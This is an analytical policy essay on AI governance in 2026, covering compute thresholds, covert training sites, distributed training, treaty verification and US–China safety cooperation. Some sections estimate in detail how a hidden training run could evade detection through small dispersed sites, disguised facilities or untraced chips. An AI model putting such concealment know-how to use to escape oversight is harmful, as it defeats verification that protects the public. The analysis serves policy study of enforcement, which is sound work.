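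The day before the joint statement, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few AI laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses first, and defenders will not know what to replace. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not rely on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval, even though both had reportedly paused.

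The history of RSA supports Goldwasser's view on whether a discovery will stay secret, but a temporary pause only has to last until defenders have replaced the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If models as capable as those that found the weaknesses went on sale in December 2026, and open-weight models matched them three to seven months later, anyone could download one starting sometime between March and July 2027. Banks, hospitals and governments would then have very little time, and many of them move more slowly than AI companies. This estimate assumes that an attacker needs only the model, but an attack may also take a great deal of compute and expert help.

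A pause also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted. A state can store encrypted traffic now and read it once it learns how to break the encryption. Moving to stronger encryption sooner limits how much more traffic the state can collect and later read.

Rivals learned from the announcement that two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used cryptography, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them, which narrows their own search for the weaknesses. But without a public warning, few organisations would have hurried to replace systems that appeared to work. Announcing the danger while withholding the methods was probably the best compromise available.

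The NSA is considering stricter rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies handle such research.

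Mandatory clearances would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption programs. Supporters of the program PGP got around the rules by printing its source code as a book, which they could lawfully send abroad for others to scan. A different weakness of clearances is that they normally require American citizenship. MacroPolo found that only 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but those who have not could do the same mathematics for an employer in another country.

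## Keeping AI training at home below a limit

A government that wants to slow its own AI developers could limit how much computation they put into any one model. The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A developer can work out how much computation a training run needs before starting it. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead ban systems based on their capabilities, which are hard to judge before the systems are built.

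### How to count training computation

For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. With *N* weights and *D* tokens, the total is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training compute, *C*, is about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. An inspector without the developer's records can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run.

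A rule that limits training compute has to specify which of a model's weights count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only the weights used, its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting every weight would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much.

It also has to specify which computation counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways to make a model more capable without crossing a threshold. A developer can train an existing model further, have it learn from a larger one, enlarge it after its first training, or let it compute for longer when it answers.

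### Where to set the limit

Existing laws impose duties on developers who train models above a threshold, but don't ban the training. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who use more than 10^26. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them.

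The strictest detailed proposal for a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Several good models from 2025 are not far above the ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations.

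*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to base the limit on computation. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, whereas a limit on computation applies before the model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would therefore have to control far smaller computers, and other countries could not be sure that the government had deleted every copy.

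*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these proposals with Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The loosest ban would allow a thousand times as much computation as the strictest. Miotti would also cap the speed of a computing cluster at 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. A cluster running at Aguirre's cap would reach 10^27 operations in 116 days, while one running at Miotti's would need just over three years. A speed cap therefore gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run.

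### Could a large training site stay hidden?

Suppose a company secretly wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days. An H100 might deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. The company would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The site would draw about 40 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. That assumption is reasonable, since *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. The site would be much smaller if the limit were lower or the company were willing to train for longer.

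| Size of run | Finished in 100 days | Finished in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 operations | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 79 chips, 0.1 MW |

Satellite detection works well only for sites in the top row of the table. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs large chiller plants or an array of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At one megawatt, the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt cluster fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

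Researchers who look for data centres in public sources miss many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes combining satellite images with building permits, air-quality permits for backup generators, and company statements. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The researchers look for the largest sites first, so the capacity they miss is not necessarily hidden. However, most of the owners they study do not try to hide their sites.

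Electricity records can narrow the search because a training site draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Data centres above 0.1 megawatts number 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

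Chip purchases may be a better clue to the hidden run than power use. Investigators could trace most chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million AI chips worldwide remain unaccounted for, and the hidden run would need only 3% of them. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because their buyers have already avoided leaving records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts, but warns that a well-hidden site with good security could still escape detection.

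Builders, technicians and researchers might also report a secret project, especially for a reward. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the risk of exposure grows with the length of the project. Using fewer chips for longer makes the company's site harder for satellites to find, but gives staff more time to report it.

Moving the site under water would not help much. Teague and colleagues think undersea cables could supply the power and seawater would make cooling easy, but repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a run on 29,000 chips would have about 14 interruptions a day, and some would need a technician to reseat a part by hand. Microsoft's largest test capsule drew 240 kilowatts, so the site would need about 170 capsules of that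 size. Ships that can lay the power cables are few and easy to track. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A company would still find it very hard to hide the 40-megawatt site from its own government, which can demand electricity records, search buildings and question staff. A site belonging to another government would be much harder to find, because that government controls the local power company and can refuse entry to inspectors.

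### How a fixed limit weakens

A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After two years, the hidden site would need only about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts to finish the run in 100 days.

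The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year from earlier research. Rahman assumes about 1.5-fold under a treaty that also restricted AI research.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
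| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

A limit of 10^26 operations would already have missed much of the frontier in 2026. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders use such estimates to calculate efficiency gains, so if they overestimated the computation for recent models more than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than they thought.

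The sixfold rate may not hold far into the future. It is an average over past models, and researchers may run out of easy improvements. They also find improvements by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A strict limit on all computing would therefore slow the gains, but a limit on single training runs would still let developers run thousands of small experiments.

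Some of the gains also depend on larger models. A distilled model may look very efficient, but only because its training total leaves out the computation someone else used to train the larger model it learned from. Part of that gain would disappear if a limit stopped everyone from training large models, but not if one country allowed the training or people could still download existing large models. The calculation also covers only abilities that models already have, so it can't show how much computation a new, more dangerous ability would take.

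### Training split between distant sites

A developer could also split a training run among sites that are each too small to attract attention. In ordinary training, chips share results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

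A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then share only the changes to their weights, combine them and continue training from the result. In early tests, exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every step made the model only slightly worse.

Developers can also compress what the sites send. Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion weights, so a full update at 32 bits per weight would be 288 gigabytes and take more than six hours to upload at 100 megabits a second. The sites sent only the largest changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which cut the update to about 2 gigabytes and the upload time to under three minutes. Each site sent an update only once every 30 steps.

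Their run was the largest of its kind when they published it in March 2026. The model did about as well as Meta's older Llama 2 70B on several standard tests but worse on some others. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6%. In July, *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, described a smaller model that 330 contributors had trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The training took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations.

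Large companies are improving distributed training for their own reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips continue when another fails. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, splitting the work into 16 groups raised the share of useful computing time from 40% to 86%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-weight model trained this way across four American regions matched one trained at a single site. A government that stopped research on distributed training would therefore also stop work that makes ordinary data centres more reliable.

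Splitting a run across sites still wastes computation. The *Agora* run was 63% as efficient as ordinary training on H100s. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and suggests that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one. For the 10^26 run, eight sites would need about 43,000 chips in total, up from 29,000 at one site. But each of the eight would draw less than 8 megawatts, below the size that satellites detect well.

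Rahman modelled a more extreme case, with every site below the strictest proposed registration limit of 16 H100s. Over ordinary internet connections, reaching 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as at one site. The hardware needed to exceed a limit would cost less than $2 million at 10^24 operations and billions of dollars at 10^26. At 10^26, the small sites' lack of memory would also make the model only about as good as one from a well-planned ordinary run a fifth the size. These results are rough because Rahman had to extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

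No one had come close to 10^26 operations this way by March 2026. Lidin and colleagues' run was about 200 times smaller. Epoch AI found that such runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10^26 in under two years. Epoch doubts that they will catch up with frontier training runs this decade, mainly because their organisers lack the chips. At its peak, the volunteer computing project Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

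The registration limit would also have covered the participants in the Covenant run. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 20 H100s. Consumer graphics cards like those in the *Agora* run are harder to control, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

### Would developers move abroad?

A developer could also obey the limit at home and train in another country. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison. Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialised computers. In April 2021 China had 46% of the world's Bitcoin computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government cracked down in May and June, and by July the measured Chinese share was close to zero. The world total fell by about half, then recovered by around the end of the year. The American share rose from 17% in April to 38% in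 January 2022.

China's share of mining was back up to 22% by September. The Cambridge researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, so many miners in China had probably kept running and hidden behind relays for a few months. By January 2022 the ban had cut China's share by about half, but it had not reduced mining worldwide.

Evidence from climate policy suggests the opposite. Carbon leakage occurs when a carbon price at home shifts emissions abroad, and economists measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) compared 25 studies and found estimates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%, mostly from economic models. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) used actual trade data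 and found no evidence of leakage. However, Europe's carbon price was low in the years studied, and many factories received free permits.

An AI developer is harder to move than a Bitcoin mine, which needs little more than cheap electricity. Its customers, investors and employees' families are at home, and it needs permission to export its chips. But it can train its models abroad without moving the company, as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done in Southeast Asia. A national limit would therefore need to cover what a company and its subsidiaries do abroad, as the American rule on rented chips does.

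Even a low rate of relocation could defeat the purpose of a domestic limit. If 14% of emissions move abroad, the climate still gets 86% of the benefit, but if one AI developer in ten moves and builds the dangerous model, the compliance of the other nine achieves very little. Foreign competitors may also build it even if no developer moves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined the pause, the next country might take a couple of years.

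### Can hardware checks and lower limits keep pace?

Supporters of compute limits know that a fixed limit will become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do. The panel would lower the limit when a new model matches an earlier model's score with less computation. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

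If the yearly gain were sixfold, an annual review would be too slow. A run just under a 10^25 limit in December could produce a model as good as one that would have taken almost 6 × 10^25 in January. The panel would have to halve the limit about every four and a half months to keep it equally strict. Each cut would also cover more universities and ordinary businesses, until inspectors had to watch tens of thousands of sites instead of about a thousand. Lowering the limit would not affect models already trained.

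Chips that keep a trustworthy count of their own operations could make monitoring on this scale affordable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for debugging, but they do not resist tampering, and nobody has built a working prototype that does. Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware check and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become common. The shortest total is five and a half years. If the computation needed for today's abilities fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 19,000 in that time. At Rahman's slower rate, it would fall by a factor of only nine.

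Some checks are ready now, including physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and measurements of power use. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic or capping connection speeds. Chip registries, rewards for informants and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters would work better, in part because a training run split between clusters needs more chips than an ordinary one.

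These checks would work best if a government started early. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow almost every new chip from the factory, because few factories make them. Chips sold before the registry began would be much harder to find. If a government registered new chips, the hidden stock would shrink as the old ones wore out. That would help keep a strict limit enforceable for some years if efficiency improved slowly.

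Such a limit would probably require restrictions on AI research as well, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft. At Rahman's slower rate of algorithmic progress, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training would take 11 years to come within reach of a 10^24 FLOP run, instead of less than three. Barnett suggests keeping track of the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. However, some of these researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems can do the research, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

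## How separate national AI systems affect cooperation on safety

A country's limit on AI training achieves more if other countries adopt it too, and each will want to check that the others comply. Governments also need each other for simpler things, such as warnings about accidents. Checking compliance and sharing warnings both become harder if every country builds AI behind its own barriers, although some barriers may also limit how many people can get dangerous models.

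*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes a strong form of AI sovereignty, in which a country gets all its data, chips, talent and energy at home, from a weak form, in which trusted allies can supply some of them. Almost no country could achieve the strong form, but the United States and China have each moved towards it.

### How separation could make AI less safe

Serious AI failures are rare enough that one country may go a long time without seeing a particular one. If a model has a fault that appears once in 10 million uses, a country that uses the model a million times a month would wait ten months, on average, for the first case. If ten such countries shared their reports, they would all learn of the fault after about a month, and nine of them could act before it happened to them. Sharing helps less when each country runs a different model, but models trained in similar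 ways often have similar weaknesses.

Countries that test models separately may get results they can't compare. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but a rule against models that score above 50% would allow this model in the first institute's country and block it in the second's. Tanner and colleagues list fragmented standards among the risks of sovereign AI.

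Governments would also know less about their rivals' models. Anyone can now download and examine the best open Chinese models. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American models. If China barred foreigners from its best models, as Chinese officials discussed in the summer of 2026, American testers would lose this source of information. Chinese testers already have no lawful access to some American models.

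Inspection requires more trust than testing does. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). A country that helps to design a monitoring device could also hide a back door in it and later use that to fake compliance. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare largely because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also expose a country's weak points.

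Separate hardware makes verification even harder. While the United States and China both train AI on Nvidia chips, their experts can at least study the same device. If Chinese data centres switch to Huawei's chips, American inspectors will have to rely on a counter built in a Chinese factory, much as Chinese inspectors already have to rely on one designed by an American company.

Frazier worries mainly about an arms race. When a government treats AI as a matter of national security, it directs money and talent to military uses and restricts research to people with security clearances. Other governments see less of that research, suspect the worst and do the same, which creates the hostility each was preparing for. This is plausible, but Frazier's examples don't show how strong the effect is. One example is the Paris summit of February 2025, where French officials spent much of their effort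 promoting the French developer Mistral instead of safety rules. But in November 2026 France hosted the signing of a safety declaration, which Mistral signed, so a government can evidently promote a domestic developer and still cooperate on safety.

### How separation could make AI safer

A country with a secure lead has time to be careful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the United States leads China by about six months, so American developers could spend that long on extra safety work without falling behind. If the two countries were level, the same work would put the United States behind.

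It is less clear that developers would use a lead this way. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a national lead is of little use to a company whose closest competitor is also American. The government would have to make them all wait. It would also have to be confident that the lead was real, which is difficult when a rival may have stolen a model or kept its best one secret.

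Barriers can also reduce the number of organisations that hold a dangerous model. The risk of a disaster, like the risk of a leak, grows with the number of holders. If each holder has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 6% with three holders and 26% with fifteen. This supports denying models and chips to others, and it also counts against fifteen countries each building their own frontier model.

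Denying other countries access to advanced AI can encourage them to become self-sufficient, which increases the number of countries that have it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, describes the foreign reaction when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. The incident drew attention to what such a model might do, but people abroad worried mainly that Washington had a "kill switch", which strengthened the case for building their own models.

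Separation has two other benefits. Using different models protects countries from all suffering the same fault at once, and governments can compare the results of different rules. If the EU's safety evaluations prevent accidents that occur under looser laws, other countries can copy those evaluations. But comparing rules requires everyone to count accidents the same way. A country that makes companies report every incident will look more dangerous than one that asks for no reports. Governments therefore need some cooperation to learn anything from their different rules.

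### When a state keeps an agreement

A simple model helps to show how separation affects a treaty. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *F* the penalty if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. The state keeps the agreement when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. By its own measure of its interests, either country would gain 20 points from secretly training one and lose 100 points through reduced trade and retaliation if caught. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is 30 points, which is more than the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. It would become worthwhile if the chance of detection fell below 20%.

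A state that restrains itself without an agreement faces a different calculation. Let *B* be the harm it avoids if nobody builds the dangerous model, *c* the cost of not building it, and *L* the chance that somebody else builds it anyway, perhaps with leaked weights or know-how. Restraint is worthwhile when

(1 − *L*) × *B* > *c*.

If *B* is 100 and *c* is 30, a state gains from restraint when *L* is 20%, because it gives up 30 to avoid an expected harm of 80. When *L* is 80%, restraint avoids an expected harm of only 20, so the state does better to go ahead. Leakage therefore weakens the case for unilateral restraint and makes an agreement more valuable, but separate national systems make an agreement harder to enforce.

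Foreign suppliers, cloud companies, customers and visiting researchers can all notice a forbidden project. A country that does without them removes most of these witnesses, which lowers *p*. It also has less foreign trade to lose, which lowers *F*.

| Situation (the gain from cheating is 20 in each) | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected industries | 30% | 100 | 30 | State complies |
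| Separate industries, same penalty | 10% | 100 | 10 | State cheats |
| Separate industries, less trade to lose | 10% | 60 | 6 | State cheats |
| Separate industries, with agreed inspections | 40% | 60 | 24 | State complies |

The last row shows that countries with separate AI systems can still reach agreements. If both sides accept formal inspections, inspectors can replace the observers that trade would have provided.

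False accusations also matter. If a state that obeys has a chance *f* of being punished by mistake, it gains less by obeying, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*) × *F* > *G*.

With *p* at 30%, *f* at 15% and *F* at 100, the left side is only 15, so the state cheats even though the chance of detection hasn't changed. Governments that know little about each other's data centres will probably make more false accusations, so giving honest states ways to prove their innocence is as useful here as improving detection.

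The United States can threaten to cut off advanced chips to a country that depends on them, but it already denies China many of these chips, which weakens the threat. It could restore the threat by selling China more chips in return for safety commitments, since China would then have something to lose. The Stanford memo suggests a similar bargain for other countries, with guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. According to the memo, this would be hard because many governments don't trust American guarantees, some have little that Washington wants, and many consider catastrophic AI risks remote.

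The model leaves out timing. A penalty of 100 won't deter a country that expects to become too powerful to punish before anyone notices it cheating. A country will also see much more value in cheating if it thinks its rival is cheating, so suspicion alone can break an agreement that both sides would have preferred to keep.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Several international arrangements on AI safety existed by late 2026, but none gave anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run or inspect a site in another country.

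| Arrangement | United States and China | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | The United States was a founding member and China was not | Nothing binding; members choose to run joint tests |
| International AI Safety Report | Both contributed to the interim edition | Nothing; it summarises research |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Both | Hold talks and set up the channel |
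| Paris Call | Neither government signed | Keep political promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | It addresses both | Nothing unless governments negotiate a framework |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began under a different name in November 2024, with the institutes or offices of nine countries and the EU. Its members have tried testing the same model together, using software from Britain and Singapore. Joint testing is the most direct remedy for mismatched tests, but it doesn't help with China while China remains outside the network.

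The International AI Safety Report has wider participation. Its May 2024 interim edition involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN. Agreeing on the evidence gives governments a common starting point, but they can accept the same findings and still want opposite policies.

#### The American–Chinese channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

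On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent described the proposal as a way to communicate, not a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks did not cover controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen them.

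Days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical on these points. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

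By mid-November, the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what the other side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks they had promised for that month.

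A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. AI incidents may develop faster than that one, so the two governments would benefit from agreeing in advance on what to report and how quickly to reply.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, which remained open to other signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the ten companies,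 Sakana AI of Japan.

Developers make the firmest promises. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would make the results easier to compare.

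The declaration is much weaker on incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Three American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed although the US government did not. Companies can therefore cooperate across borders on some safety measures without waiting for a treaty. But neither list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

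#### The UN appeal

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further two weeks later, at the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other. In a speech covered by The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

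The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use two existing UN bodies for this work: a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence and a forum where they can all discuss AI policy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wants common methods for verifying risks. As Secretary-General, he can't impose these proposals on member states.

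The Barbados summit also called for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for them to share. Without such help, these countries may see little reason to accept safety rules. The pools could make verification easier, because several governments would have a right to know who was using the chips, but they would also put more computing power in more places.

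### Safety topics that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical safety work in which rivals might cooperate. For each, they considered whether cooperation could make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

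| Area | Work that seems safer to share | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computation a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security; hidden back doors |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for risk management | Rules written to favour one country's companies |
| Infrastructure | Open software for running tests | Shared computers that someone could misuse or tamper with |
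| Evaluations | Statistics for judging whether a test is reliable; tests for biased answers | Tests of hacking or biological weapons ability; ways to get the best performance from a model |

Verification is relatively safe because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. If a company declares that a training run used 10^24 operations, an inspector needs to check only that number, not the training method. Both sides could also publish the software for a monitoring system and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a back door harder to hide.

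Protocols mostly contain common knowledge. Two countries can agree on what counts as a serious incident without giving each other access to their models. They could also agree on general standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

Evaluations are harder to cooperate on because a good test for a capability can also help developers build it. A developer who wants a model to be good at hacking can use a hacking test to measure progress. Testers also look for ways to improve a model's performance so they can find out what it can do at its best, and some of these methods are useful to everyone. Asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

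This ranking is a reasoned judgement by researchers, many of whom work on AI safety, and not a measurement of what past cooperation has leaked. They considered only the risks of cooperating in each area, not the benefits, and the safest topics may not be the most useful. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident reveals almost nothing, but it won't help either government find out whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Governments could find that out with tests, but those are the tests they have most reason to keep secret.

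Countries could compromise by sharing conclusions but not methods. An American institute could tell its Chinese counterpart that a widely available model had crossed an agreed danger level, but withhold the test questions it used. The Chinese institute would have to trust the result or repeat the work with its own test. It would at least know which model to examine, although a developer might also learn from the warning which model to copy.

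### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The US government first wanted them for weapons in Europe, where allied forces might seize or misuse them.

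Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States then shared the basic design of these locks with the Soviet Union. It had an obvious interest in doing so, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The early locks were also simple enough that the Americans could explain the idea without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Each country could build its own locks and choose its own codes, so neither had to trust equipment from the other.

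Several features of this case made sharing unusually easy, and AI lacks most of them. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, though it might make a government more willing to deploy one. Many AI safety techniques, however, also make models more useful. For instance, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful advice and makes it a better product, so a rival that receives the technique gets both benefits.

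Engineers could also test whether a warhead's lock worked. No test shows as convincingly whether a powerful model will behave safely in new situations, so a country could share its best safety method and still not know whether its rival's models were safe. The two superpowers also controlled their own warheads, whereas private companies own most frontier models and may not want to give their methods to a foreign competitor.

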